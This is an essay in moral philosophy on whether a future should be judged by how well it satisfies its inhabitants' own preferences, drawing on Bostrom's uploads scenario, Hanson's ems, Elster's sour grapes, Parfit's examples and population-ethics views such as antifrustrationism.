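# Descendants' own preference satisfaction as a standard for the future, and the adaptive preference objection

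## The question and the terms it uses

The preference standard is the view that a future is good to the extent that it satisfies the preferences its inhabitants actually have. It extends to whole generations an idea that many economists and philosophers hold about individuals, that a life goes well for someone when she gets what she wants. The standard is attractive for remote descendants because nobody alive today has to impose present tastes on them. But if competition over many generations produces people who want whatever life the competition leaves them, almost any outcome will meet the standard. Philosophers have a version of this worry in ordinary human cases about adaptive preferences, which form when a person with few options comes to want, or to accept, what is available.

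### All work and no fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a future that raises the problem sharply. Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far led to creatures with minds, language and culture. He responds with two scenarios involving mind uploading, which means scanning a human brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. In one scenario, uploads hand over so many of their mental functions to specialised modules that eventually nobody conscious is left. He calls the other "All-Work-And-No-Fun".

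In this scenario, consciousness survives, but the things people enjoy for their own sake do not. Bostrom's examples include humor, love, games, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport. People have a taste for these because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but he saw no reason to be confident that it will keep helping. What maximises fitness in the future may be "nothing but non-stop high-intensity drudgery", dull and repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal of some economic measure. Even if the workers are conscious, he thinks the world would be "radically impoverished" in the qualities that give value to life.

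Bostrom held that we have no strong reason for or against treating this outcome as the default, but he gave some reasons for thinking it less far-fetched than it sounds. Human wants are badly out of step with human circumstances. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would be donating to sperm or egg banks, and hardly anyone wants to. If technology and institutions stayed as they are, people would probably evolve preferences that fit those conditions better, such as a direct desire for offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Our prosperity depends partly on the mismatch, because average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves at will and double their numbers in days, which would push income down towards subsistence. Uploads with time-consuming hobbies would then lose out to those without them. Dancing and poetry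 might survive as hard-to-fake signals of quality, like the peacock's tail, but Bostrom suspected that auditing firms able to inspect a mind directly would verify quality more efficiently.

He called the losers in this competition "eudaemonic agents", meaning agents who keep consciousness and their hobbyist interests. They might die out, or they might live on indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the population with a shrinking share of its wealth. Bostrom counted the second outcome as a disaster too, because the resources their competitors consumed could have gone to more meaningful lives.

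Bostrom never asks in the paper what would follow if the workers wanted exactly this life. The word "drudgery" suggests that they would rather be elsewhere, and much of the scenario's horror may come from that suggestion. Yet his own premises make willing workers quite likely. If selection can shape people's desires about children to fit what their circumstances reward, it can presumably do the same for their desires about work. He even assumes that some people alive today would "happily" forgo leisure if it made them fitter, though he mentions them to argue that they would multiply and eventually dominate the population even if nobody new of this type ever arose.

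Other writers on uploads have focused more on willingness. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), expected fast and cheap copying to make the evolution of values a powerful force again, so that most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. His later book *The Age of Em* describes such a society, in which employers copy a tiny, hand-picked group of people. A reviewer at the economics site Econlib (2016) asked why the copies would not then come mostly from humble workaholics, content to serve their employers without complaint. Bostrom came close to the question in a footnote to *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a passage of his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that even if all the workers were constantly well pleased with their condition, the outcome might be deeply objectionable on other grounds, and that moral theories disagree about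 which grounds those are.

### Generalists and specialists

A simpler example with two kinds of agent helps show what being "well pleased" amounts to. Generalists have ten equally strong desires, for things such as friends, music, children and interesting work, and their lives fulfil six of them. Specialists have one desire, to keep accurate ledgers, and their lives fulfil it. A generalist has more fulfilled desires than a specialist, but she also has four unfulfilled ones, while the specialist has none.

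The specialist resembles a well-known example in moral philosophy. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* treats the disagreement over this case as fundamental, with some readers thinking that counting grass really is the best life for her and others unable to believe it. The specialist case differs in scale, because specialists could make up the whole population rather than one eccentric among many other people.

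When a specialist gets what she wants, this need not involve any particular feeling. Preference satisfaction, in the sense philosophers and economists use, is a relation between what a person wants and how the world is. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the usual condition: a desire is fulfilled just if the desired state of affairs occurs, whatever the person feels. A climber wants to have climbed Everest rather than merely to believe that she has, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) puts it. Derek Parfit, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), pressed the point with a stranger whom he meets once, hopes will recover from a fatal disease, and never sees again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit has got what he wanted and will never know it. (Parfit thought it implausible that the recovery makes his own life go better, and many defenders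 of desire theories have looked for a way to exclude such cases.)

Felt satisfaction is a person's feeling or report of being content. A person can have felt satisfaction without preference satisfaction, or the reverse. Suppose a specialist's one desire is that her ledgers be accurate. If they contain an error that nobody ever finds, she can be pleased with her work even though her desire is frustrated. If the ledgers are perfect but she constantly dreads mistakes, she feels terrible even though she has everything she wants.

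Bostrom's later discussion gives some reason to take the anxious bookkeeper seriously. He argued that uploads' moods would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and that in an unregulated economy the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made the workers most productive. That mood might be joyful eagerness, which could make the era quite pleasant, but it might equally be a sullen or anxious fixation on getting the job done without errors. In the longer run, pleasure and pain might vanish altogether if some other system of motivation worked better for artificial agents. So a future could satisfy its inhabitants' preferences well even if they felt little satisfaction or had no feelings at all.

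The example also helps with a second distinction, about how a population comes to want different things. Suppose it begins with ninety generalists and ten specialists. Each generalist leaves one successor like herself, and each specialist leaves two. After ten generations there are still ninety generalists, but there are 10,240 specialists, about 99 percent of the population. Nobody has lost interest in friends or music, though an observer comparing the two dates might think they had. This is selection, in which the mix of wants changes because some kinds of agent leave more successors than others.

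Suppose instead that all hundred begin as generalists, that only ledgers are available for years, and that one by one they stop caring about anything else. The population again ends up wanting only ledgers, but this time through individual adaptation, meaning that each member's own preferences have changed.

Biologists make the same distinction. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin (1983) contrast "transformational" theories, in which a system changes because each of its members changes, with Darwin's "variational" theory, in which the proportions of different types change. In Lamarck's account, each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed its longer neck on to its offspring. In Darwin's, a sorting process can make the species longer-necked even though no individual giraffe changes.

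Real histories could mix the two, as Bostrom's scenario does. Some of his workers descend from people who never cared much for leisure. He also says that eudaemonic agents may survive the competition by losing their old inclinations or by keeping them permanently suppressed. An agent whose inclinations are suppressed still wants music and friends but does not get them. Her life goes badly by the preference standard, so her case is not a problem for that standard.

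### Three theories of well-being

Whether a specialist's life is good for her depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually follow Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three groups.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a person's well-being depends only on how their life feels to them.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, with stronger desires counting for more. On this view, the specialist does about as well as her single desire allows. Theorists who add up fulfilled desires may still rank her differently from those who look at what a person wants for her life as a whole.

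Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, a friendless specialist lacks something good even if she never feels the lack. Bostrom's catalogue of love, art and sport lists the *enjoyment* of these things for their own sake, so a hedonist could accept much of his complaint, even though the catalogue resembles an objective list.

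### The fox and the grapes

The standard illustration of an adaptive preference is the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's version, a fox nearly dead of hunger sees some apparently ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He wants them but cannot reach them, so he says they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine seems to have some sympathy for the fox, and ends by asking whether this was better than complaining.

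In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge a policy by the welfare it produces. If welfare is getting what one wants, then keeping the fox away from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he cannot have them. It would be odd to justify his exclusion by an opinion that the exclusion produced.

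According to the preface to the 2016 edition, the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration because La Fontaine's fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. In a cleaner case, he would know how they taste and simply stop wanting them, or come to want not to eat them. He would then be making no mistake, and his desire would match the world. If satisfying desires is all that matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be just as good as changing the world to satisfy it. The preface writer allows that perhaps it sometimes is, but says Elster insists that the fox would have done better if somebody had given him the grapes.

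The fox wanted the grapes at first, but some philosophers use "adaptive preference" more widely. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* counts a preference as adaptive if the agent's feasible options shape it, whether from the start or by changing it later. On this usage, someone who grew up with nothing but ledgers, and never wanted anything else, could have an adaptive preference for ledgers.

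### Two arguments

The dispute over Bostrom's willing workers comes down to two short arguments. Call one the argument from satisfaction:

1. The workers have what they want.
2. A life goes well for someone to the extent that she has what she wants.
3. A future is good to the extent that its inhabitants' lives go well for them.
4. So the workers' future is good.

Premise 2 is a desire theory of well-being. Premise 3 goes further, since a person could accept the desire theory and still think that great art, for example, makes a world better whether or not it improves anyone's life. Much of the argument's appeal comes from a plausible thought about humility. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson advises readers who recoil from their likely descendants to look first at what those descendants enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to what they would say against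 us. He adds that if a reader does all this and still disowns them, he cannot confidently call that reader wrong.

Call the other the argument from adaptation:

1. Competition shaped the workers' wants to fit a poor life.
2. When some process has fitted a person's wants to a poor life, the fact that she has what she wants does not show that her life is good.
3. So the workers' satisfaction does not show that their future is good.

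The conclusion is only that the argument from satisfaction does not support the claim that the future is good. Someone who accepts this can still hold that the future is good for another reason, for instance because the workers spend their days in joyful eagerness.

Both premises can be challenged. The first describes the workers' life as poor. If "poor" means that they do not get what they want, the premise is false of them. It must mean that their life falls short by some measure other than their own preferences, and a defender of the preference standard will ask what that measure is. The second premise is persuasive because of the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. A specialist descended from specialists never had an earlier desire to give up, so the premise may not apply to them.

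## Judging a future by what its inhabitants want

### From wants to a score

A defender of the preference standard has to judge the specialists' future by what the specialists want. The usual method is to take each inhabitant's own ranking of how things could go, measure how high the actual world falls in that ranking, and add up the results.

People can disagree even about who counts as an inhabitant. Bryan Caplan, an economist who reviewed Hanson's *The Age of Em*, described on Econlib a conversation in which he and Hanson agreed almost completely about future living standards but summarised them in opposite ways. Hanson said that most creatures recognisably descended from us would live near subsistence. Caplan said that humans would stay well above subsistence, while intelligent machines that vastly outnumbered them would earn only enough to keep going. Whether this society is rich or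 mostly poor depends on whether the machines are counted along with biological humans. Asking the inhabitants what they want cannot settle this, because the judge first has to know whom to ask.

People have preferences about many things that hardly affect them, so anyone judging a future may want to count only some of these. Parfit described a "Success Theory", which counts only a person's desires about her own life. Suppose an exile wants his children to do well, and an avalanche kills one of them without his ever hearing of it. On the Success Theory, this is not bad for him. But suppose he also wanted to be a good parent, and his children's lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them. Then his own life has gone worse, even if he never finds out, and Parfit argued that the same holds if their lives fail after his death. By the same reasoning, people today who try hard to leave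 behind descendants who love music might lose something if those descendants care only about ledgers. The preference standard leaves out this loss because it counts only the preferences of people living in the future being judged.

A ranking gives an order but no distances, so the next step needs numbers. For each inhabitant, the satisfaction score is

s = (u(actual) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

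Here u is the person's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. The number for the world as it turns out is u(actual). Among the outcomes under consideration, u(best) is the number for the one she would like most, and u(worst) the number for the one she would like least. Her score s is 1 if she gets her favourite outcome and 0 if she gets her least favourite. For a future with n inhabitants, the total is S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

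On the standard theory of choice under risk, the numbers come from a person's attitude to gambles. Offer someone a choice between her actual life and a gamble with probability p of her best outcome and probability 1 − p of her worst. If p is close to 1 she will gamble, and if it is close to 0 she will keep what she has. Somewhere in between she does not mind which she gets, and there

u(actual) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst).

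Solving for p gives the formula for s. So a person with a score of 0.6 is indifferent between her life and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of everything she wants and a 40 percent chance of the worst outcome. Doubling all her utilities, or adding 100 to each, leaves the score unchanged.

If utility is the number of desires a person's life fulfils, the generalist scores (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6 and the specialist scores (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1.0.

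### Why ask the inhabitants?

The economist John Harsanyi called the principle behind this procedure "preference autonomy". He wrote, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Earlier economists had a more practical reason for studying preferences. A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he wanted something he could measure, and money could measure those states only indirectly, through people's desires. Later welfare economists stopped referring to states of consciousness and came to equate welfare with preference satisfaction.

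The main philosophical argument for judging a future by what its inhabitants want is that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she finds attractive, at least if she is rational and aware. Peter Railton put the principle in roughly those words, and Heathwood suspects that many people simply find it right. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. If a well-meaning visitor gives a specialist a violin and a circle of friends, and she goes back to her ledgers, the visitor may not have done anything for her.

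Desire theorists also explain why friendship and knowledge look like goods for everyone by pointing out that nearly everyone wants them. Heathwood thinks that if someone truly did not want them, it would be at least as plausible to say that they do not benefit her as to say that they do. This claim is fairly modest, but the example probably cannot support a stronger one, because someone already convinced that a friendless life is a poor one will not change her mind on hearing that the friendless person disagrees.

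We also have a reason to distrust outsiders who call a life poor when the person living it values it. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson, who points out that foragers living next to farmers often despised farming culture, and that farmers often despised industrial culture. Many of them must have felt like disowning any descendants who adopted the new culture. He compares them to parents who think of disowning a child for working for a cigarette manufacturer. Such parents ought to find out first whether opposition to smoking is one of their core values or an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper.

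History is good evidence for Hanson's case against relying on disgust, but weaker evidence for relying on the inhabitants' approval. If each era shapes people's tastes, the residents of a bad era might approve of it about as warmly as the residents of a good one approve of theirs, and a judge could hardly use their approval to tell the two eras apart.

### Hanson and Caplan on emulated workers

Hanson's view resembles the preference standard, but he uses a somewhat different test. In the future he describes, most uploads (he calls them "ems", short for emulations) earn barely enough to exist and spend half or more of their waking hours working hard. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argues that their poverty would be much milder than ours, since they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or grime. Nearly everyone would be poor, so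 poverty would not bring the same pain of low status, and ems could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

When he evaluates such futures, Hanson usually asks whether the lives in them are worth living. In the passage on disowning one's descendants, he says the new era might contain far more creatures who "consider their lives worth living". He has written elsewhere that it sounds good to him to add trillions of ems with such lives to the billions of humans who would exist anyway. He reasons similarly about poor people today, who are badly off compared with the rich. He thinks their lives are good on average, and he does not see why it would be better if they had never existed.

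A life worth living is different from a life with a high satisfaction score. The score compares a person's life with the best and worst outcomes she could have had, while Hanson's test compares it with not existing. Someone with a score of 0.2 may be very glad to be alive, and someone with 0.6 may wish she had never been born if the outcomes below hers are horrible enough. Since s is never negative, adding a miserable inhabitant never lowers the total S, and raises it if her score is above zero. Anyone who wants misery to count against a future has to add a zero point to the formula. The claim that extra people above that point make a future better needs a further argument from population ethics.

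Hanson's test is whether lives are worth living, and he treats the residents' own opinion of their lives as important evidence. He does not claim that they get most of what they want. A huge population of ems who were glad to exist but had many frustrated desires would easily pass his test, even if their average satisfaction was low.

Hanson is also reluctant to deliver verdicts. In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he begins his evaluation of the em world by saying that the answer depends on the criteria. He mentions a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues in which people judging possible futures for 2050 cared mainly about how warm and moral future people would be, and very little about pleasure, wealth, poverty or freedom. If that is typical, most people asked about the specialists would want to know whether they were kind. Hanson suspects that such answers partly serve to make a good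 impression, since people show respect for social norms by caring whether future people follow them.

Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best) and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they naturally go extinct. He gave a 5 to a future that reaches the em stage, because it would have a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans then died out a year later, the score would drop only to 4.9. Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole is worth a huge amount. He also accused Caplan of caring what atoms a creature is made of. They disagree mainly about who counts as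 an inhabitant, so a better measure of satisfaction would not settle their dispute.

Caplan's other criticisms concern what the ems would get. He asks why their creators would not use the threat of pain, hunger or sudden death to make them work. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator for skilled workers, because employers today rarely use it. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, an option slaves lack, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. If Caplan is right, the ems' lives may well go badly by the preference standard too, and that standard is enough to explain what is wrong with those lives.

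He never quite argues that willing workers with few other wants would have bad lives. He ends by hoping that the age of em arrives, because he thinks ems selected for docility would not seriously threaten mankind. An objection to the specialists' future has to come from outside this exchange.

### Comparing a specialist with a generalist

The specialist scored 1.0 and the generalist 0.6 because the formula, in their case, measures the share of desires that each life fulfils. If we count fulfilled desires instead, the generalist scores 6 and the specialist 1. Both measures ignore how intense the desires are. Parfit describes a weighted version in which each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger numbers for more intense desires.

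Suppose each of the generalist's desires has a strength of 1, and the strength of the specialist's desire varies.

| Measure | Generalist | Specialist, strength 1 | Specialist, strength 3 | Specialist, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of desires met | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share, weighted by strength | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Number of desires met | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total strength of desires met | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
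| Strength met minus strength unmet | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

A specialist with a mild interest in ledgers beats the generalist only on the two shares. If her interest has strength 3, she also wins when unmet desires count against the generalist. At strength 10, she cares about her ledgers as much as the generalist cares about everything combined, and she wins on every measure except the simple count.

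The number of fulfilled desires is the least defensible of these measures, because nobody knows how to count desires. If we split the specialist's desire for a thousand-page ledger into one desire per page, she has a thousand fulfilled desires instead of one. Weighting desires by strength avoids this, as long as we divide the strength of the original desire among the pages.

The differences become large when selection changes the mix of generalists and specialists. In the earlier example, the ninety generalists stayed at ninety while the ten specialists became 10,240. The average share of desires met rises from 0.64 to about 0.997, while the average number met falls from 5.5 to about 1.04. The first average shows near-perfect satisfaction and the second shows a collapse, although each generalist and each specialist lives exactly as her predecessors did.

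A judge who weights desires by strength must also compare one person's desires with another's. A specialist's choices between gambles show how much she cares about accuracy compared with other things she cares about, but not whether she cares about accuracy more than a generalist cares about music. The formula avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that a preference theorist can compare people's welfare only by what he called the zero-one rule, which sets the top of each person's ranking at 1 and the bottom at 0. According to a summary of his argument, *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, he thought this was the one correct method if utilities have upper and lower limits. If they have no limits, he thought comparison was impossible, because the distance above and below any option would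 be infinite for everybody. Hausman accepted that people compare each other's welfare all the time, but he saw little reason to think these everyday comparisons are about preference satisfaction.

According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman then argued against the preference theory on the grounds that the zero-one rule is unfair, and that a conception of well-being is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people. The rule might be unfair because moving the mild specialist from inaccurate to accurate ledgers raises the total by 1, as much as giving a generalist all ten things she longs for. Weintraub replies that Hausman has not shown that the zero-one rule is the only one available, and that if a theory of well-being must permit fair comparisons, this requirement also undermines other plausible theories.

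Economists who normalize utilities have more practical reasons for doing so. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) mentions that normalizing stops people from overshadowing everyone else by reporting extremely high utilities. That is a good reason when people are competing for a share of something and might exaggerate, but a weaker one when we are judging whether a population of lukewarm bookkeepers is really better off than one of frustrated music lovers.

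The scores also depend on which outcomes we include. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that summing utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives, and that Kenneth Arrow recognized this in 1951. Suppose we add an outcome in which everyone is in lifelong agony and all the ledgers are wrong. Both kinds of agent like it less than what they have. If the generalist's utility for it is −10, her score becomes (6 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.8. The specialist cares only about ledgers, so her score is still 1.0. Adding an outcome that nobody will face has halved the gap between their scores.

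*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) offers preference theorists a possible alternative. In its theory, people's utilities are comparable when they share a common unit of measurement, and the paper works out when such a unit exists. If generalists and specialists shared one, a specialist's weak desire for accurate ledgers could count as weak. But this would help only against the lukewarm specialist, since the fervent one in the last column of the table would do even better than before.

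### Raising the score by changing the wants

Harsanyi's principle is a way to decide what is good for a given individual, whose wants are already in place. While her wants stay fixed, her score can rise only if the world improves by her own standards. When selection or adaptation changes what people want, the utility function in the formula changes too. A generalist who has six of the ten things she wants can reach a score of 1.0 either by getting the other four or by ceasing to want them.

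The second method may take far fewer resources. Suppose that a hundred generalists share 600 units of resources and that each desire takes one unit to meet. Their average score is 0.6, and raising it to 1.0 would take 1,000 units. If they all came to want only accurate ledgers, 100 units would be enough, leaving 500. A government that cared only about the average score would have good reason to use some of those 500 units to change what its citizens want.

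Asking people which situation they prefer does not help much, as one of Parfit's examples shows. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing that he would never regret whichever he chose. If we judge the evenings by the preferences he would have after choosing, each is better than the other, which is a contradiction.

Parfit's solution is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have in each alternative. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This is a sensible way to choose between evenings, but when applied to changes in what people want, it favours whatever produces the most enthusiasm. A generalist may be mildly glad of a life that fulfils six of her desires, and if she adapted she might be ecstatic about her ledgers. On Parfit's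 test, the adaptation would then be better for her, and better still if it made her fanatical.

Going back to totals solves only part of the problem. A generalist who simply loses her four unmet desires gains nothing in the total strength of desires met, but people can still raise the total by acquiring new desires that are strong and easy to fulfil.

### Parfit's drug and preferences about a whole life

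In Parfit's best-known example of this, someone who knows that you believe in adding up fulfilled desires offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, the injections bring no pleasure, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

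Most people would refuse the injection, and Parfit supposes that anyone who became addicted would always regret it. But the regret might be much weaker than each morning's desire for the drug, so anyone who judges a life by its total of fulfilled desires must count the injection as a benefit. Even if the wish to be free of the drug were a hundred times as strong as one morning's desire, and we counted it once, 101 mornings would outweigh it. Parfit finds it implausible that the injection is a benefit, and so will nearly everyone else. Adding up fulfilled desires in the same way would give a very high score to a future in which everybody took the drug.

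Parfit rejects the obvious response of ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, because it implies that agony could not be bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony desperately wants not to be in that state, but she would also prefer not to have that desire, because without it she would not be in pain. Her desire would therefore be ignored.

Parfit recommends counting only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. An addict's desire for the drug each morning is local, so it doesn't count. Her preference not to live as an addict is global, and it already takes the morning desires into account. Parfit also imagines a choice between fifty years of extremely good life and an indefinitely long life that is always just barely worth living. If we add up fulfilled desires, the long life eventually has the higher total.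 He does not believe it would be the better life for him, and he thinks he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he actually had.

Global preferences may also narrow the gap between the specialist and the generalist. The generalist's 0.6 came from counting her ten desires separately. If the six fulfilled ones hold her life together, she might rank it very close to the best life she can imagine, and a score based on her ranking of whole lives could be 0.9 or more. That would raise the score of the generalists' future without lowering that of the specialists'.

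It is much less clear that global preferences stop the specialist from getting a perfect score. Suppose she wants a life of keeping accurate ledgers. That preference is about her whole life, and it is completely satisfied. Unlike the addict, who objected to her own addiction, she has no objection to anything. She is more like the man who counts blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics but still prefers to count. Parfit concedes that on the Success Theory counting could be the better life for him. He also warns against defending the theory by saying that real people never have such preferences, because anyone who admits that the imagined preference might be for something bad has already given up the theory.

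The specialist may instead have no view of her life as a whole. Perhaps she wants this page to be accurate, and tomorrow she will want the same of the next one. Then a judge who counts only global preferences has nothing to measure. Heathwood raises this difficulty about people who do not or cannot have global desires, and the specialist seems a likely example, since nothing in her work rewards her for thinking about her life as a whole. Giving her a score of zero implies that her life contains nothing good for her simply because she never thinks about it in this way. Leaving out people like her would exclude 99 percent of the population by the end of the earlier example. Heathwood also cites Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who question whether someone's global desires should always prevail over conflicting local ones.

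Whole-life preferences are a better standard when the change happens within one person's life. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but increase her satisfaction over her lifetime. If she prefers not to take it, out of loyalty to what she now cares about, taking it could be worse for her despite the added satisfaction. A generalist who foresaw her own adaptation might refuse it for the same reason.

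Her refusal matters only if her earlier preferences still count after she has lost them. Heathwood's skydiving example suggests that they may not. Someone wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but comes to hate the idea as the day approaches. It seems to be in his interest to stay on the ground, however strong and long-lasting the old desire was. A defender of the generalist could reply that he wanted to skydive only on condition that he would still want to when the time came. Some desires, such as a wish about what should happen to one's body after death, are not conditional in this way. Her desire to go on loving her friends might be like that, because she fears the very day when she stops caring about them. But if Parfit is right that we should compare the strength of her preferences before and after the change, even this desire could be outweighed by a strong enough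 enthusiasm for ledgers.

Heathwood suggests a different way of handling the drug. "Wanting" something can mean merely being disposed to try to get it, or it can mean finding it truly appealing. The addict's desire seems to be merely a disposition, so a theory that counted only what appeals to people could ignore it. Such a theory would also give a lower score to one of the workers Bostrom described, who is anxiously fixated on avoiding errors and finds nothing attractive in a correct ledger. A specialist who loves her work, though, would keep her perfect score.

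## Whether creating satisfied people makes a future good

Even if every specialist's life goes well for her, the argument from satisfaction still needs a step from good lives to a good future. That step seems obvious for people who already exist, since things get better if someone's life improves and nobody else's gets worse. But the specialists exist only because their future came about. If history had gone differently, there would have been other people, or nobody, and no specialist would have existed to be deprived of anything. Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its main theories disagree about whether adding satisfied people makes an outcome better.

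### Different futures contain different people

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, uses the cases of two women to introduce the difficulty. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she has a painless treatment, her child will have a disease and die at forty instead of eighty. Refusing the treatment would be much worse for her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at forty, after a life that is likely to be well worth living. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

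Most people think that Clare should wait to have a child. But if she doesn't, she has not made things worse for her child, who would never have existed if she had waited. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also arises on a large scale, because a person grows from one particular egg and sperm, and almost any change in her parents' lives before her conception would have led to a different person being born. Parfit argued that such effects spread over time instead of fading. If a community chooses a cheap energy policy that warms the planet, the floods and heat waves of later centuries will kill people who would not have existed under the expensive policy. Parfit still thought the cheap policy made things much worse.

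Selection raises the same problem. A specialist descended from specialists did not lose friends because of the competition, and without it she might never have existed. But a generalist who gradually stops caring about her friends existed before the change, so it can make her worse off.

Three possible futures illustrate the disagreement. Future A contains 1,000 generalists with scores of 0.6. Future B contains 1,000 different people, all specialists, with scores of 1.0. Future C contains nobody. Everyone in A and B has a life worth living and is glad to exist. The views of people alive today are set aside for now.

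| View | What it counts | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | Sum of scores | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | B best, then A, then C |
| Antifrustrationism | Unmet desires | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie, A is worst |
| Narrow person-affecting | People for whom it is worse than another outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | No outcome is worse than another |
| Procreation asymmetry | Miserable lives | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason to create A or B, and none against |
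| Wide person-affecting | Benefits to each person, and to all | 0.6 each, 600 in all | 1.0 each, 1,000 in all | No benefits | B best, then A, then C |

### Adding up the satisfaction

Someone who adds up scores can easily assess the cases of Clare and the specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that theories of this kind are impersonal, meaning that an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, whoever has it. By this standard, B is better than A by 400 points, and both are better than an empty world.

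This method rewards numbers as well as satisfaction. In the earlier example of selection, the ninety generalists contribute 54 points however long the process runs, while the specialists contribute 10 at the start and 10,240 after ten generations. Adding up well-being also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. (Hanson, who likes the sound of trillions of extra ems with lives worth living, may not find it so repugnant.)

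Some philosophers have tried to avoid this result by changing how the total is calculated. One proposal adds the amount by which each life exceeds a critical level and subtracts the amount by which it falls short. With a critical level of 0.7, A scores −100, B scores 300 and C scores 0. The generalists' world is now worse than an empty one, although everyone in it is glad to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further objection, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion: the theory can rank a population of worthwhile lives below a population of lives that are worse than nothing. Using the average instead of the total avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that adding a very happy generalist to B makes things worse, because anyone less than perfectly satisfied lowers B's average.

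### Counting only unmet desires

Christoph Fehige, a German philosopher, accepts preferences as a standard but objects to adding up satisfied ones. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, write that in essence morality is all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences. In his own contribution to that volume, *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his summary: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

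The idea that creating a desire and then fulfilling it gains nothing is easiest to accept when the desire is silly. Suppose a pill makes you want the number of books in your local library to be even, and it is even. You have one more fulfilled desire than before, but the pill doesn't seem to have done you any good. Parfit's example of the addictive drug supports the same conclusion. Fehige applies this idea to creating people. On this view, creating a specialist along with her accurate ledgers gains nothing either, so B is exactly as good as C.

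Antifrustrationism therefore blocks the argument from satisfaction without implying that the specialists' lives are poor in any way. But it also implies that A is worse than an empty world, because the generalists have 4,000 unmet desires, even though 6,000 of their desires come true. And B ties with C only if every desire in B is met. If one specialist miscopies one figure and nobody ever notices, B contains an unmet desire, and it would have been better if none of the thousand had existed. Since every real person has some unfulfilled desires, the theory also implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, leaving aside our effects on others. Most people will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

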